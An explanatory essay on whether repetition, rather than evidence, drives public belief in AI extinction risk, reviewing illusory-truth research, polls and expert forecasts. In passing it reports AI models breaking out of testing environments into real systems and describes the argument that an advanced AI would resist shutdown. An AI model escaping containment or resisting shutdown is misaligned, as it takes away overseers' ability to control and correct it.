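# Can repetition, rather than evidence, drive belief in AI extinction risk?

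## What the question is, and what would count as an answer

The extinction claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) recounts that in May 2023 many of the best-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The claim was already old by then, and people have continued to encounter it in the news, in films such as *The Terminator*, in books such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in statements from AI companies. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told students at Oxford that the risk had not gone away, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*.

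By September 2026, most Americans were worried that AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about this. A Politico poll two weeks earlier found that 63% feared AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The cause of this worry is less clear. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The effect doesn't depend on anyone giving a reason for the statement. Some of the concern might therefore come from exposure alone, meaning simply encountering a claim, with or without reasons.

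Journalists have tended to assume an answer. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the Politico respondents as believing what AI leaders tell them, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the same result as following warnings from industry figures. Both may be right, but a poll taken after a warning shows only that the warning came first, and much else had happened that summer.

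### A forecast nobody can check

People can look up the capital of Madagascar, but they can't check the extinction claim that way. It concerns a future event without precedent, and nobody would be left to record the outcome that would confirm it most fully.

If a decade passes without AI killing all humans, that will do little to show whose estimate of the risk was better. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making AI systems act on human goals and values. Someone who says 10% gives a safe decade a probability of 90%, and someone who says 1% gives it 99%. A safe decade is only 1.1 times as probable on the lower estimate, so it would be weak evidence for that estimate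 over the higher one.

Experts also disagree. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of catastrophe, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists argued with "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

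Track records have not yet broken the tie. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open, until the questions for 2030 resolve, whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk.

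Anyone asking how the public came to its view must therefore do so without knowing whether that view is correct. In any case, the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, since people can arrive at a true belief through repetition or a false one through careful argument.

### Four routes from hearing to believing

A person who hears the extinction claim can come to believe it through repetition, through trust in the speaker, through argument, or through events.

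Of the ways a person can come to believe a claim, repetition requires the least from them. Once the claim is familiar, it is easy to process and feels true, and the person may not remember where it came from.

Trust depends on who is speaking. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Colleagues then vouched for parts of what he said. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). A listener who knows nothing about AI can reasonably take notice of that, as a patient does of a doctor. But in the Quinnipiac poll 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is evidence against the idea that the public simply takes those leaders' word. People may trust a researcher who gives up a job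 to speak, or distrust may itself add to the worry, since a dangerous technology seems worse when people one distrusts control it.

An argument gives reasons to believe a claim. One well-known argument holds that an advanced AI would resist being switched off whatever its goal, because it could not reach the goal once it was off. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) summarises another, in which AI might begin improving AI faster than humans can understand or contain, producing systems too capable for their makers to control. Someone persuaded by an argument should be able to say which step convinced them, and should reconsider if that step fails.

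Events are things that have happened, as opposed to things people have said. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. Nobody died, and a break-in is far from extinction. But such incidents are more likely if AI is hard to control than if it is easy to control, so they are some evidence of the risk.

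One news story can change a reader's belief by all four routes. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports the claim that AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. She identifies the speaker, Coxon, as an insider with three years at the leading companies. She gives some of his reasons, which are that the systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that progress is not slowing. She also mentions the summer's break-ins. Many of her readers had already seen the claim, because Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. A reader who finishes the article more worried than before could have been influenced by any or several of these routes, and would give a pollster the same answer in every case, so polls alone cannot show which routes were responsible.

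Other stories give readers a different mix of testimony and argument. GDN Online reported Hubinger's figure and added that he had not spelled out how AI would wipe people out, so its readers got a named person's claim with very little argument for it.

The routes also overlap in the reader's mind. *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* (Schwarz, Newman and Leach, 2016) lists five things people ask about a statement: whether others believe it, whether there is much evidence, whether it fits what they already think, whether it makes a good story, and whether the source is credible. People can answer each question by checking or by feel, and familiarity sways the answers they reach by feel. For instance, seeing a face repeatedly is enough to make the person seem more honest. So people may trust an expert partly because they have seen that expert on television many times.

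### The same question about dismissal

People come to believe that the risk is hype or science fiction in these same ways. "Fear marketing" is a short, easy phrase, and Axios found many people applying it to Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Even Coxon's warning repeated the rival claim, since he felt obliged to write that it was not a marketing stunt. Sceptics can trust LeCun, and they have arguments, for example that AI systems will remain tools without goals of their own, or that people can always turn them off. They can also point to events, mostly alarms that came to nothing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, for example, Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

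People can also dismiss AI risk without having examined the arguments for it. Among the 111 AI experts Field surveyed, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Yet 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Their lack of concern may explain their unfamiliarity, rather than the reverse, since people who find a subject unconvincing do not usually read much about it. The sample also skews the result. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, where concern and familiarity would naturally go together.

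### Four terms from statistics

Experiments can separate the routes where polls cannot. Reading them takes a little vocabulary.

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. For example, Hubinger's credence in human extinction within a decade was above 10%. Credence differs from concern, which is what most polls measure. Two people can both put the risk at 5%, yet one may worry about it much more than the other.

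A randomised experiment lets chance decide who receives which treatment, so on average the groups differ in nothing else. Field's survey software, for example, gave each expert one of four passages at random, one of them a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. If the groups' opinions then diverged by more than chance would explain, the passages caused the difference. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median probability (the middle answer) they gave to an AI catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Something that evening changed their views, but they had chosen to come, nobody surveyed a comparison group, and the event supplied arguments, authority and repetition together.

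An effect size measures how large a difference is by dividing the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of scores from their average. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) had 91 students in Oslo rate 30 statements for interest, do a short puzzle, and then judge the truth of 60 statements, half of which they had just seen. On a scale from 1 to 6, the repeated statements averaged 4.28 and the new ones 4.11. Dividing this gap of 0.17 by the standard deviation of about 0.5 gives an effect size of about a third. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of a third puts the average repeated statement above about 63% of the new ones. Papers report effect sizes as *d* or *g*, which differ only by a correction for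 small samples.

In *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh cite a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies of repetition that found effect sizes between 0.39 and 0.49. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to get a steadier estimate than any single study can give.

### What an answer would look like

The question is how much repetition contributes to a person's belief in AI extinction risk. That amount is the difference between the person's present credence in the extinction claim and the credence they would hold after hearing the same arguments from the same speakers, with the same events in the news, but without the repetition. Nobody can observe the second credence, so the evidence has to be indirect.

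Each route leaves somewhat different evidence. If repetition drives belief, credence should rise with the number of times people have met the claim, a bare assertion should work about as well as a reasoned one, and the speaker should matter little. If trust drives belief, the effect should change with the speaker. If argument does, the people who followed the reasons should move furthest, and a good rebuttal should bring them part of the way back. The effect of events is the hardest to isolate, because an incident that might change minds also leads to news coverage that repeats the claim.

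Asking how much of a belief comes from repetition and how much from trust also makes sense only if the two effects roughly add up. If repetition worked only for statements attributed to experts, the extra belief would come from the combination, and any division of it would be arbitrary. The Oslo experiment tested this by showing statements in the judging phase with the name of an expert body, the name of an unqualified layperson, or no name. Expert names raised the average rating from 4.17 to 4.55, and lay names lowered it to 3.88. Repetition raised ratings by about the same amount in all three conditions, roughly half as much as an expert's name did. This suggests that the two effects could be measured separately, but a sample of 91 students could easily have missed a small interaction, and the students were judging single sentences about matters such as education, health and politics, with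 no argument attached.

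## How repetition raises judged truth

The Oslo experiment by Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues follows a design that psychologists have used, with variations, for almost fifty years. In the exposure phase, people read some statements or do a small task with them. In the test phase, a minute to several months later, they rate the truth of the same statements mixed with new ones. The statements are usually trivia that few people know, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days." Careful experimenters rotate the statements so that each is old for some participants and new for others. That way, a gap between the average ratings of old and new statements can't be due to the old ones being more plausible to begin with.

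Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977, in a study that Hassan and Barber (2021) describe in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. In three sessions, weeks apart, participants judged the truth of plausible statements, some true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). Half of the statements in the second and third sessions were ones they had judged before. Their truth ratings of the repeated statements rose from each session to the next, although nobody had given them any evidence about those statements in the meantime.

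False statements gained as much as true ones, and later studies have mostly agreed. Repetition therefore doesn't help people to sort truth from falsehood.

### How large the effect is

The best current estimate of how much repetition raises judged truth comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies, conducted from 1977 to 2025 with 31,184 participants. They excluded experiments that showed people a statement several times before they rated it, so the result describes the effect of a single earlier exposure. The average effect was *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of averages that fit the data) of 0.30 to 0.44.

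That figure includes a correction for publication bias, a familiar problem in psychology in which studies with weak results are less likely to be published. Small studies give noisy results, some too high and some too low, so if researchers published all of them, they would scatter evenly around the average of the large studies. Ye and colleagues instead found many small studies with large, statistically significant effects (too big to attribute easily to chance) and few with weak or negative ones. Some disappointing results probably never reached a journal, although small studies can also differ from large ones for other reasons. To correct for this, the team modelled how the effects changed with the precision of the studies and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. This method works less well when studies differ greatly from one another, as these do.

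Missing numbers are another weakness. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had planned a meta-analysis but gave it up because too many papers left out the figures needed to calculate an effect size. Ye and colleagues went ahead by estimating the missing standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effects. When they repeated the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values, the average effect moved only between 0.35 and 0.44. This doesn't remove the objection, but it makes it unlikely that the estimates produced the whole effect.

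The differences between studies matter more for anyone who wants to apply the result. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than their average of 0.37. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one in five is zero or negative. Some of this spread has a known source, such as experiments in which researchers marked statements as false, but all the features the team examined explained only about 37% of the variance between studies. The average therefore combines very different situations, and the effect for a new kind of claim could differ from it.

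In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025), 166 German speakers rated trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Their average ratings of new statements centred on 3.64, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 between people. On this scale, an effect of 0.37 is 0.37 × 0.45, or about 0.17 points. It would raise the average from 3.64 to 3.81, which is about 3% of the distance from 1 to 6. The gap in Oslo was also 0.17 points, and the gap in Calio and colleagues' first session was 0.19.

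A poll is different because it puts one statement to many people, and people disagree about a single statement much more than they differ in their averages over twenty. In Calio and colleagues' pretest, ratings of a single statement typically had a standard deviation of about 1.36, so 0.17 points is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. If opinion about a claim followed a bell curve and half the public leaned towards believing it, a shift of that size would raise the share of believers to about 55%. This is a rough calculation for one earlier encounter with a piece of trivia. It suggests that a pollster could detect the effect, but that it would not turn a sceptical public into a worried one.

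### How the effect grows and fades

Few people have met the extinction claim only once, so it matters what further encounters add. Hassan and Barber ran two experiments on this. In the first, 51 American adults rated how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, which came up one, three, five, seven or nine times in random order. A week later they rated the truth of those statements and of 50 new ones, from 1 to 6. In the second experiment, 57 people saw statements up to 27 times. All the statements were in fact true, so that nobody would go home misinformed. The average truth ratings were these:

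| Times seen a week earlier | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

Judged truth rose most at the second encounter, when people rated a statement they had seen once before. In the second experiment, that gain was 0.62 points. Eight more showings added 0.52 points, and the next eighteen added 0.09, which could easily have been chance.

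Hassan and Barber call this growth logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the number of encounters adds about the same amount. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line did, but the average ratings flattened even faster than a logarithmic curve would. Going from one encounter to 28 is nearly five doublings, so the first doubling should have supplied about a fifth of the total gain, but it supplied half.

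These experiments are more reliable on the shape of the curve than on the size of the effect. A single earlier showing had an effect of 0.59 and 0.88, well above the 0.37 in the meta-analysis, and unusually large effects are common in small samples. Many participants also dropped out, leaving 57 of the 151 people who agreed to take part in the second experiment in the analysis. They saw all their repetitions in a little over an hour, whereas people meet claims about AI over months and years. Hassan and Barber expect repetition to work better when it is spread out, and mention preliminary results of their own that suggest this.

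Repetition can also work against a speaker. Hassan and Barber recount a study by Koch and Zerback, who gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" appeared in it between one and seven times. Repetition itself made the sentence more believable, but readers also noticed that someone was trying to persuade them, so they trusted the speaker less, which lowered their belief again. Warnings and reassurances about AI usually come from people who visibly want to be believed, unlike the unattributed trivia in laboratory studies. The curve for trivia may therefore overstate how much the tenth or twentieth warning adds to belief.

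The effect also fades. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed British adults for a month after publishing their analysis plan. Participants first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of 16 of them and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. A day, a week and a month later, they rated a different 16 of the sorted statements alongside 16 more new ones. In total, 567 people gave usable ratings in at least one of the four tests. Straight after the sorting task, people rated the repeated statements 0.68 points higher than the new ones. The gap was 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. It shrank because ratings of the repeated statements fell, while ratings of new ones barely changed.

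About a fifth of the initial effect remained after a month. The team equates a tenth of a point with an effect size of about 0.2, so the remaining effect size is a little under 0.3.

Ye and colleagues found a less regular pattern. Their average effect was 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 within the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. After adjusting for other study features, they found few significant differences between these delays. But those averages come from different experiments with different tasks, and comparing across experiments can easily hide a decline. Henderson, Simons and Barr used the same people and the same procedure at every delay, so their study is the better guide.

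If the extinction claim behaves like trivia, one headline read in 2023 probably has little effect on a reader's belief today. When the claim returns to the news every few weeks, each encounter may restore the faded effect, though neither experiment tested this. The repetition curve also suggests that another headline raises belief most among people who have hardly heard the claim, and very little among people who follow AI closely and see it every day.

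### Whether knowledge protects people

Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repeating a statement raised its truth ratings even when participants knew better. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition sways people only when they don't know the answer. The researchers used some statements that most people can judge correctly and some that few can, and they checked afterwards what each participant knew. One of the false statements was that the leopard is the fastest land animal.

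There are two ways this could happen. People might search their memory first and fall back on how easy the statement feels only when they find nothing. Or the feeling of ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, might settle the matter before they search at all. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, set out both accounts as formulas. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the right answer when they look for it, F the probability that ease leads them to answer "true", and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The chance that they call a false statement true is then:

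- if knowledge comes first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- if ease comes first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

If people recognise a falsehood 80% of the time and otherwise guess true or false equally often, both accounts predict that 10% will call it true before repetition. If repetition then raises F from 0 to 0.1, the figure rises to 11% if knowledge comes first, which is still good protection. It rises to 19% if ease comes first, so knowledge then protects people rather little.

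Fazio and colleagues compared the accounts using data from a second experiment. According to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which reanalyses those data, 39 participants judged 176 statements as either true or false. Half were true, half were common knowledge, and half had appeared in an exposure phase. The ease-first account fitted the answers better, and Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes neglect what they know.

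*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. The original knowledge-first model assumed that people spot a known falsehood as readily as they confirm a known truth. This is doubtful, since a true statement matches what is in memory, whereas a false one has to be compared with it and found wrong. Once the model allowed for this difference, the two accounts did about equally well on existing data. The paper also reports two experiments, with 324 participants in total, designed to distinguish between the accounts. The first included blatant falsehoods because belief in those has plenty of room to rise with repetition, while belief in a well-known truth has almost none. The results favoured the knowledge-first account.

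In three experiments, Schmidt and Heck varied the share of true statements among those that people had to judge. Repetition appeared to make people worse at telling true from false, as the ease-first account predicts. But if people know truths better than falsehoods, the results do not rule out the knowledge-first account. The dispute remains open and now depends largely on whether that assumption holds.

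The dispute between the two formulas matters little for the extinction claim, because nobody can retrieve the answer to a question about the future of AI. K is therefore zero, both formulas reduce to F + (1 − F) × G, and repetition has its full effect under either one. The dispute matters more for people who feel that they know the answer, for instance because they are certain that anyone can unplug a computer. Repetition also has less visible effect on people with strong opinions. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* recounts earlier work by Fazio and colleagues, who found the largest effect for statements that about half of people accept.

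### Differences between people

An average effect could mean that everyone shifts a little or that some people shift a lot. In the month-long study by Henderson and colleagues, 85% of participants gave higher ratings overall to the repeated statements, though about half would have done so by chance if repetition had no effect. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, used statistical models to separate chance from real differences between people in eight data sets. They concluded that the great majority of people trust repeated statements more, while a minority reliably trust them less.

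If susceptibility is a lasting trait, people who show a large effect one week should tend to show a large one the next. Calio and colleagues tested this by running their experiment twice, about a week apart, with different statements. People's scores in the two sessions were almost uncorrelated (0.04). But the scores were very noisy. When the researchers split the statements from one session into two random halves, a person's score on one half barely predicted their score on the other. They therefore could not tell whether susceptibility changes from week to week.

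De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, found the opposite with more data. They collected 108,600 truth judgments from 543 people in five sessions over 33 days, or 200 per person, compared with 80 in the experiment by Calio and colleagues. The effect of repetition differed consistently between people, ranging from almost nothing to large. Unlike Schnuerch and colleagues, they found nobody who consistently believed repeated statements less. More data make it easier to separate a person's disposition from noise, but this may not explain the whole disagreement.

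The noise also weakens the popular conclusion that clever or reflective people are just as susceptible as everyone else. *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences* is the most thorough study of that question, and across its experiments the size of the effect was unrelated to cognitive ability or thinking style. But as Calio and colleagues point out, a person's score varies so much from one measurement to another that it can't be expected to correlate with anything else. Intelligence may offer no protection, or the measures may have been too crude to detect any.

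People are poor judges of their own susceptibility to repetition. In *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, participants predicted a smaller effect than occurred, and a smaller one for themselves than for others. Someone who thinks that hype has frightened other people about AI but that their own calm is reasoned, or that the industry's reassurances have worked on everyone but them, may be making this mistake.

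### Judging truth at the first encounter

The effect of repetition varies greatly with what people do when they first encounter a statement. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.47 when participants had only read or heard the statements, and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task such as rating interest. When participants had judged at first exposure whether the statements were true, the effect fell to 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.23, so there may have been no effect. A general warning that some statements would be false made no significant difference.

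Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this with samples large enough to detect quite small effects. They wrote claims about products from invented brands and labelled some as advertising and some as the findings of scientific studies. The rest had no source. In the first experiment, 527 people read 60 of these claims, did about a minute of arithmetic, and then rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer. Neither the advertising label nor the share of advertising in what they read (20% or 60%) made a significant difference.

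In the second experiment, another 519 people did the same thing, except that they rated the truth of each claim when they first saw it. They did not later rate these repeated claims as significantly truer than new ones. The labels now had a small effect, as people gave slightly lower ratings to claims they had first seen labeled as advertising. Bell and colleagues ran the reading and judging tasks as separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to one or the other. But both samples came from the same online panel and saw the same materials, and the result agrees with the meta-analysis.

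Outside the laboratory, people seldom rate the truth of what they read. Bell and colleagues suggest that uncritical reading may be closer to how people take in information in many everyday settings. Someone who scrolls past a headline about AI and extinction is probably more like the participants in the first experiment than those in the second, unless they stop to ask whether the headline is right.

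Stopping to ask whether a statement is true does not seem to protect people from the illusory truth effect for long. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit disappears after about two days, and Bell and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the effect returned after a week. This would also explain why Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found the effect even though their participants judged the truth of every statement at every session, since weeks passed before they saw a statement again.

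## Why familiar claims feel true

Psychologists most often explain the illusory truth effect by processing fluency, the feeling of ease when taking in a statement. According to Hassan and Barber, encountering a statement once makes it easier to process the next time, and people take that ease as a sign that the statement is true because they have learned from experience that ease and truth tend to go together. This habit may be sensible in everyday life, but it misleads people in a laboratory, where a sentence about giraffes feels easy only because an experimenter showed it to them ten minutes earlier. Henderson and colleagues note that if the source of the ease is obvious, people may attribute it to the repetition instead.

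### Ease from other sources

If ease is what matters, a statement that is easy to process for reasons other than repetition should also seem truer. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) was the first study to test this idea, according to Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011). In it, 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", shown on a white screen in colours that were either easy to read (blue or red) or harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. The colour of a sentence is no evidence about geography, so ease alone seems to have made the difference. The effect size was small, at about 0.13, roughly a third of the average for repetition.

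Even that may be too high. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them truer. After pooling these results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought. This is a problem for the simplest version of the fluency account, because making the statements easier to read did not make them more believable. A defender of the account can reply that contrast only makes the letters easier to see, whereas repetition also makes the meaning easier to grasp.

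Other experiments tested whether people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth by trying to teach them the opposite. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007), participants went through a learning phase in which ease was paired with falsehood, and afterwards they judged easy statements to be less true. In a further experiment, participants learned this pairing from colour contrast and then applied it to statements that were easy because they had seen them before. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* reports a conflicting result. The link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition, and participants who had reversed it for colour did not apply the reversal to repeated statements. If that result is right, repetition affects judgments of truth in some way that legible print doesn't.

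Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, conclude that repeated statements automatically become easier to process but that people can change how they interpret that ease. Their interpretation also depends on the question. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, found that people were more likely to say a statement was being used as fake news on social media if it had been repeated. Without that context, repetition made statements seem less false. By extension, someone who has often heard that AI could end humanity might be more likely to agree when a pollster asks whether the claim is true, and also when a pollster asks whether it is hype.

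Repetition may make a claim seem truer even without making it easier to process. *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* describes an earlier experiment by Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach in which participants first saw 20 statements in unreadable form, then 40 readable ones. The experimenters told them that half of the 40 were the statements they had been unable to read. Participants rated those as truer, although they had never read them before, so an earlier reading can't have made them easier to process. Perhaps people also reason that a statement is more likely to be right if it keeps coming up, or perhaps the participants guessed what result the experimenters wanted.

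### Links between ideas

*A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) proposes a newer explanation, that people judge a statement by whether the ideas it brings to mind fit together in memory. A person who reads for the first time that AI could wipe out humanity already has ideas about AI and about extinction, but may not have connected them. Reading the sentence connects them, so the next time the person reads it, the ideas fit together better and the person judges the sentence to be truer. Connections can also be negative. If a person has learned that two things exclude each other, the ideas in a sentence that joins them fit together badly.

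Five experiments tested the theory. In the first three, people's truth ratings of repeated statements depended on how many such references each statement had in memory and how coherent those references were. In the fourth, people rated new statements as truer when they shared references with statements they had seen before. The fifth set up conditions in which the theory predicts that repetition has no effect.

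The two accounts differ most clearly over contradictions. Suppose someone has read that Osorno is in Chile and now reads that Osorno is in Peru. Most of the second sentence is familiar, so it should be easier to process than a completely new one, and if only ease mattered, it should seem truer. Under the referential theory, it should seem less true because it conflicts with the connection the first sentence made. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) describes a test of this by Unkelbach and Rom with 89 people. Participants responded faster to contradictions of statements they had seen than to new statements, yet rated the contradictions as less true. Two other studies, with 58 and 45 participants, also found lower ratings for contradictions.

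That is strong evidence against an explanation based only on ease, though the samples were small. Two of the three studies, including Unkelbach and Rom's, also had a design problem. Participants rated how interesting the statements were without being warned that some might be false, so they could reasonably have assumed that the statements were facts, learned them, and rejected whatever contradicted them.

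Both accounts may be partly right. Ye and colleagues treat them as compatible because a well-connected set of ideas is also easier to retrieve and process. People could then experience coherence as ease. They also cite Udry and Barber's argument that the effect occurs only if a repeated statement keeps its meaning, so neither ease nor stronger connections are enough without that.

If only the wording mattered, repetition of the extinction claim would mean headlines that use nearly the same sentence. But if connections between ideas matter, a film about murderous robots or a story about an AI system escaping its test environment might make the claim seem more plausible to someone who has never read it. Much more of the coverage would then count as exposure, and people with no exposure would be harder to find.

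### What response times add

Two people can call the same statement true for different reasons, and the time they take to answer helps to tell those reasons apart. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (Stump, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to analyse answers and response times. The model treats a decision as a noisy walk between a "true" boundary and a "false" boundary, and the person answers when the walk reaches either one. The starting point represents any lean towards one answer before the person considers the statement. The drift rate is the average speed at which information pushes the walk towards one boundary. Non-decision time covers everything else, such as taking in the words and pressing the key.

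Someone with no information about a claim has a drift rate of zero. If they start 60% of the way from "false" to "true", the model gives them a 60% chance of answering "true". Someone who starts exactly in the middle can also answer "true" 60% of the time if the drift slightly favours it. A pollster couldn't tell these two people apart. But the first person's "true" answers will tend to be faster than their "false" ones because they start closer to "true", while in the basic model the second person's "true" and "false" answers take equally long on average.

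In the first experiment, 75 people judged whether new and repeated statements were true, after ten minutes and after a week. For repeated statements, they took less time on the non-decision stages, leaned towards "true" from the start, and accumulated information in favour of "true" faster. All three effects were weaker after a week.

The second experiment, with 81 people, timed reading and answering separately. Participants read questions, some of which they had seen before, and judged a one-word answer to each. They read the familiar questions faster and again leaned towards "true". Repetition no longer affected the drift rate when the model used only the time spent on the answer, but it did when the researchers added the reading time. They suggest that people may begin to decide while reading the question.

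So no single process seems to produce the effect. Part of it is a readiness to say "true" before weighing the statement, and that part held up in the stricter test. The faster drift depends on the time window analysed, and either ease or coherence could cause it. Schmidt and Heck similarly say that F, in the formulas that compare fluency with knowledge, may include familiarity, recognition and coherence as well as ease.

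### Belief or a passing feeling

People may call a repeated statement true without otherwise believing it. Perhaps the statement feels pleasantly familiar when they see it again, and that feeling affects only their rating. If so, exposure to the extinction claim would have no effect until someone repeated the claim and asked for an opinion.

Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, devised a way to test whether exposure to an idea creates belief in it. Beliefs imply other beliefs. For example, someone who believes it is sunny also believes it is daytime. If exposure creates a belief, it should also change people's ratings of statements that follow from that belief or conflict with it. Familiarity could raise the rating of a related statement, but there is no obvious reason it would lower one.

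The researchers wrote 24 pairs of statements about history, each with a false premise. In half of the pairs, the premise implied another false statement. For example, if the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, it must have continued through both world wars. In the other half, the premise implied that a true statement was false. For example, if no American astronaut has died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, the shuttle Columbia can't have disintegrated over Texas in 2003. These two statements share few words, so to see the conflict, a reader has to work out that Columbia had a crew and that its disintegration would have killed them.

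For Experiment 1, the researchers recruited 400 people and analyzed data from 378. They told a quarter of the recruits that the premises were facts, to check that people would draw the inferences at all. The rest took what they knew was a true-or-false quiz, which included eight of the premises. Everyone then answered some questions about themselves, took a reasoning test, and rated the truth of premises and implied statements on a six-point scale.

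Seeing a premise in the quiz made people rate claims it implied as truer and claims it contradicted as somewhat less true. The shift was 0.17 on the statistical model's scale, compared with 0.53 among people who thought the premises were facts. The 0.17 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.35.

Seeing the premises earlier hardly made them more believable. In the main test, people rated the premises they had seen no truer than the ones they had not. A second comparison found that each person's rating of the same premise did rise modestly between the first rating and the later one. A weak effect is unsurprising, since the quiz made people judge whether each premise was true when they first saw it, which almost removes the effect of repetition in other studies. But it is strange that a premise should affect belief in its implications without becoming more believable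 itself. Mikell and Powell suggested that people were trying to be consistent. Participants had answered "true" to 72% of the quiz items and may have chosen later answers to match.

In their second experiment, they dealt with this by warning 286 participants that some of the statements were false, then asking them to rate how interesting the statements were. The shift in the implied statements grew to 0.38, and the premises now showed a clear truth effect of about 0.5. The 2025 paper adds a third experiment, in which 475 people picked which of two statements the average person would find more believable. Every choice came with a reminder that the statements might be false. The shift fell to 0.14 and barely changed when the researchers excluded everyone who had suspected a hidden purpose.

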